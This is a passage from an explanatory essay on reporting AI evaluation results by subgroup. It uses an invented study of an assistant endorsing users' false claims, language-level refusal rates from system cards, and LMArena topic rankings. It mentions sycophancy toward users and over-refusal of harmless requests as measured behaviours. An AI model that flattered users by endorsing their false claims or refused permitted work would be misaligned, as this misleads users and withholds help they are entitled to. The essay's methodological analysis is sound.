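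| All, weighted by use | 2,400 (800) | | −1.0 | −3.3 to +1.4 | Negligible | |
| All, equal weights | 2,400 (800) | | +2.5 | +0.7 to +4.3 | Negligible | |

Below it, the evaluators would explain the plus sign and state that they applied a Holm correction to the family of four domain effects. They would also identify health as the worst domain, meaning the one with the largest effect in either direction, and note that they tested only the app and only first responses. They would put the 48 cells in a separate file, with raw and pooled estimates side by side.

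Both overall effects are negligible under the rules, but no single domain's effect is. A company that published only the overall verdict would mislead readers about the individual domains, even though it had followed its own plan.

The number of distinct claims matters most for law. The intervals treat the three translations of a claim as independent. If the correlation between translations were above about 0.13, the interval for law would include zero and its verdict would change to undetermined, but the other three verdicts would stay the same. A reader who saw only "600 items" would not know to ask about this correlation.

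### The interval plot

The matching plot has one row per domain, in the order the plan lists them. The horizontal axis shows the effect in percentage points, with a solid vertical line at zero and a shaded band from −5 to +5 for the margin. Each estimate is a dot with a bar showing its 95% interval. The bars for health, law and money lie to the right of the line, and the bar for coding lies to the left. The bar for law begins only 0.4 points from the line. The two overall effects appear below a gap so that readers don't mistake them for domains.

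Two effects can differ significantly even when their bars overlap. Here, two domain bars overlap until the estimates are 7.1 points apart, but a difference of 5.1 points is already significant in a single test. Readers often assume that overlapping bars mean no difference, so evaluators who want to compare two domains should plot the difference as its own row.

### Sentences that the table does and does not support

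| Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|
| The assistant endorsed users' false claims more often than third parties' in health, law and money (by 4 to 6 points) and less often in coding (by 5 points). | The assistant has no meaningful tendency to treat its users differently. |
| In health, the effect was +6 points (95% interval +2.5 to +9.5). | The assistant sides with its users most in health. |

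The first unsupported sentence applies the conclusion about the average to the assistant's behavior in general. The second treats the order of the estimates as a ranking, even though health is only 2 points above law and that difference has a standard error of 2.6 points.

### What each summary number conceals

Many readers will remember only one number, so the choice of that number matters. The first row below is the invented evaluation. Each of the other rows matches it on one summary number, although the behavior is quite different.

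| Effects in four domains | Average | Average absolute effect | Largest effect | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6, +4, +5, −5 | **+2.5** | **5.0** | **6** | **5.1** |
| +2.5, +2.5, +2.5, +2.5 | **+2.5** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| +5, +5, +5, +5 | +5.0 | **5.0** | 5 | 0 |
| +6, 0, 0, 0 | +1.5 | 1.5 | **6** | 3.0 |
| +12, +10, +11, +1 | +8.5 | 8.5 | 12 | **5.1** |

The average hides the reversal in coding. The average absolute effect shows that the assistant treats the two speakers differently, but not which one it favors. The largest effect describes only one of the four domains, and the spread is the same whether the effects fall on both sides of zero or all on one side.

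Sampling error also inflates three of the four numbers. If the assistant treated users and third parties identically, the average absolute effect would still be about 1.5 points over the four domains and about 5 points over the 48 cells, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from canceling out. If the true effects in all four domains were equal, the highest estimate would exceed the true effect by about 1.9 points on average.

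"Worst" also needs a definition, because health has the largest effect but coding has the highest level of endorsement. A reasonable press release summary would give the weighted average, the worst domain and the sign of its effect, and the number of domains with each verdict.

### What developers and third parties publish

In 2023, Burnell and colleagues called for finer-grained results instead of aggregates alone, as Mitchell and colleagues had done when they proposed model cards. Many developers now publish a model card or a longer system card with each release, but the cards vary widely in which results they include.

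*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2025), the largest survey of these documents, examined 186 reports that developers published at a model's release and 248 sources from after release. Of the later sources, 211 came from third parties, 17 from the models' own developers, and 20 from developers who tested both their own and others' models. The researchers scored the reporting from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and differences in performance between groups. A 0 meant the document reported nothing on the topic, a 1 meant a vague mention, a 2 meant a concrete result with little about the method, and a 3 meant enough detail to interpret the result.

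Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Part of that gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues found the documents. They collected developers' reports whether or not these covered the seven topics, but found third-party papers by searching for evaluations of those topics. A developer's report that ignored bias therefore received a zero, while a search for bias evaluations would not have found a third-party paper that ignored it.

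The comparison among developers doesn't have this problem. The topic closest to disaggregated evaluation is differences in performance between groups, on which Google averaged 1.33, OpenAI 1.18, Meta 0.75 and Anthropic 0.67. Among the selected developers, BigScience scored highest, at 2.33, and Ai2, AI21 Labs, Hugging Face and Z.ai scored zero.

Reuel and colleagues also found that developers' reporting on bias had declined. Meta, for instance, reported detailed bias evaluations for its first Llama models but only vague ones for its most recent release. The quarterly averages show a less clear trend, falling from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 (four models) to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 (22 models), but rising to 1.09 a quarter later. The mix of developers changes each quarter, so the comparison within one company is better evidence of a decline.

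The researchers scored how much detail a report contained, not whether the evaluation was sound. A developer could score 3 on most topics by documenting an average well, without reporting any strata.

### Two system cards from 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down by language the model's refusals of harmless requests on sensitive topics and its harmful responses to requests that violate Anthropic's rules. The breakdown also includes refusals by the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5.

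| Language | Harmless requests refused, Opus 4.5 | Harmless requests refused, Opus 4.6 | Harmful responses to violating requests, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.22% | 0.37% | 0.89% |
| Russian | 0.46% | 0.35% | 0.39% |
| French | 0.59% | 0.54% | 0.28% |
| Chinese | 0.79% | 0.56% | 0.36% |
| Korean | 0.92% | 0.82% | 0.28% |
| Hindi | 1.49% | 1.06% | 0.22% |
| Arabic | 1.35% | 1.09% | 0.13% |
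| All | 0.83% | 0.68% | 0.36% |

Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests about three times as often in Arabic as in English, and it responded harmfully to violating requests least often in Arabic and most often in English. Both results fit a model that is more cautious in Arabic, and Anthropic also suggests that the balance of caution differs slightly between languages. All of these rates are low, but a figure pooled across languages would have hidden the pattern.

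The breakdown also changes the comparison between the two models. Anthropic describes a small reduction in refusals, from 0.83% to 0.68%. The rate fell in six languages but rose in English. The overall figures match an average that weights the seven languages equally. If English accounts for more than about 57% of such requests in real use, the usage-weighted refusal rate went up.

Anthropic did not report error bars or the number of items for each language, so readers can only estimate whether the rise in English is real. If the published margin of ±0.07 points for the overall rate is a 95% interval, it implies roughly 7,500 responses per language. The rise in English would then be about 1.7 standard errors, which is inconclusive, while the gap between Arabic and English would be about five. Both figures would be lower if many of the responses came from the same prompts.

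The language results also exclude the most informative requests. Anthropic created a harder set of harmless requests with elaborate justifications but ran it only in English. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused 8.50% of these requests, compared with 0.09% of the ordinary ones.

Seven months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covered the same seven languages and 16 policy areas, but gave only one pooled rate for each of the two behaviors. It did report separate results for the model without a system prompt, where 94.67% of responses to harmful requests were harmless, and for the Claude app, where 99.53% were.

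That card gives separate results for four domains. Without a system prompt, the share of harmless responses was 99.90% for child safety, 99.67% for elections, 99.30% for suicide and self-harm, and 95.69% for disordered eating. All four are above the overall rate, so the weakest domains must be among those without a published figure. Anthropic writes that illegal substances account for most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the earlier Claude Opus 5, but it doesn't give the rate for that domain.

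Other results in the card show when readers can trust an average. On the BBQ test of stereotypes, Anthropic reports a bias score of 0.03% for questions whose text leaves the answer open, pooled over age, race, gender and other attributes. Cancellation between attributes can't explain that score, because the model answered 100% of these questions correctly and so had essentially no errors to cancel. On questions whose text contains the answer, the bias score was −0.91% and accuracy was 89.9%. The model got about a tenth of these questions wrong, so it could lean toward stereotypes on one attribute and away from them on another without the pooled score showing it.

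The card also gives an average accuracy of 94.0% on a knowledge test in 42 languages, ranging from French to Yoruba. The average would be the same if 41 languages scored 95% and the other scored 53%. For 300 harmless requests about elections, Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0% without an interval. The Wilson interval would run up to 1.3%.

### Leaderboards that let readers choose the weights

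A table with separate results lets readers calculate an average for their own mix of questions. If 80% of a hospital's questions were about health and 20% about law, the expected effect of the invented assistant there would be +5.6 points (95% interval +2.7 to +8.5), compared with −1.0 for the company's users as a whole.

*Who Defines "Best"?* applies this idea to LMArena, the public site formerly called Chatbot Arena. The researchers sorted 135,634 votes on 53 models into topics and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI. The correlation between a topic's ranking and the overall ranking ranged from 0.60 for data processing to over 0.93 for topics such as home maintenance. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

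The researchers' interface lets users select topics, set their weights and see how the ranking changes. Users can also read the prompts in a topic before relying on its name. The interface's main weakness is that it shows error ranges only when a user points at a cell, although the researchers found that finer topics make it harder to tell models apart. A user who gives a small topic a large weight may get a ranking that is mostly noise, so the interface should show the error range next to the rank.

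### Objections to publishing more

Both a long table and an average allow selective reporting. A company's communications staff may object to the table because a critic could quote the worst of its 48 cells and a marketer the best. But a company could also choose the weights behind an average, which in the invented evaluation would let it report either +2.5 or −1.0. Evaluators can make misuse harder by printing a verdict next to every number, so that anyone who presents an undetermined result as a finding has to leave out the word "undetermined". They can also begin with the sentence that the results support, because many people will copy it. These measures won't stop someone who wants to mislead, but other readers can check the quotation against the table.

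Small cells can expose individuals when the items come from real people. The sample of hospital patients described earlier included six Hispanic women over 80. If evaluators reported that the system referred 17% of them to extra care, anyone could work out that it referred one. If it had referred all six, a neighbor who knew that one of the women was in the sample would learn that the system had referred her.

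A reader can work out the hidden cell by subtraction if the table also contains the total for women over 80 and the results for every other ethnic group. The evaluators therefore have to hide a second cell or merge some groups, and list what they did. Either step reduces what readers can learn about the groups for whom data is already scarce. The invented evaluation avoids this problem because its authors wrote every item themselves.

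Developers could also train a model to do well on the published strata. *Who Defines "Best"?* cites earlier work showing that researchers reuse a small number of datasets, which encourages them to optimize for particular benchmarks. Some of this is welcome, since a developer who makes the assistant less deferential on new health questions has improved it. It is harmful when the model improves only on the test items. Evaluators can publish the strata but keep the items private, and write some new items for each release. If the model does much better on the old items than on equally difficult new ones, its developers have probably trained it on the test.

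An average is even easier to optimize. With the company's weights, changing the coding effect from −5 to −3.4 points would bring the average to zero and leave health, law and money unchanged.

The most practical objection is that teams lack the data and the time. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede et al., 2022) studied 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies, working on products such as chatbots, text prediction and fraud detection. The researchers interviewed a manager from each team, then held two 90-minute workshops in which team members designed a disaggregated evaluation of their own product. Participants had trouble choosing measures, deciding which groups to examine and collecting suitable data. Business priorities also led them to focus more on customers than on marginalized groups.

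Seven of the ten teams completed the workshops. Madaio and colleagues had encouraged teams to continue the design work during the two to six weeks between sessions, but no team did. The teams may have lacked time or given the work low priority. The researchers recruited partly through message boards about fairness, so their participants were probably more interested in the subject than most practitioners.

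A small team can start with one attribute and the data it already has. Sorting 600 existing items into three language groups takes little work, and if the results are undetermined, the team learns where to collect more data. Deciding what to measure is harder to do quickly. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that designing new evaluation frameworks is "incredibly time consuming".

Some developers omit results for individual strata even when they have the data. A company that publishes a pooled rate for seven languages, for example, has already collected the responses for each one. Another developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business measures or are required by regulation. In such companies, a customer or regulator who asks for the separate results may achieve more than a better template would.
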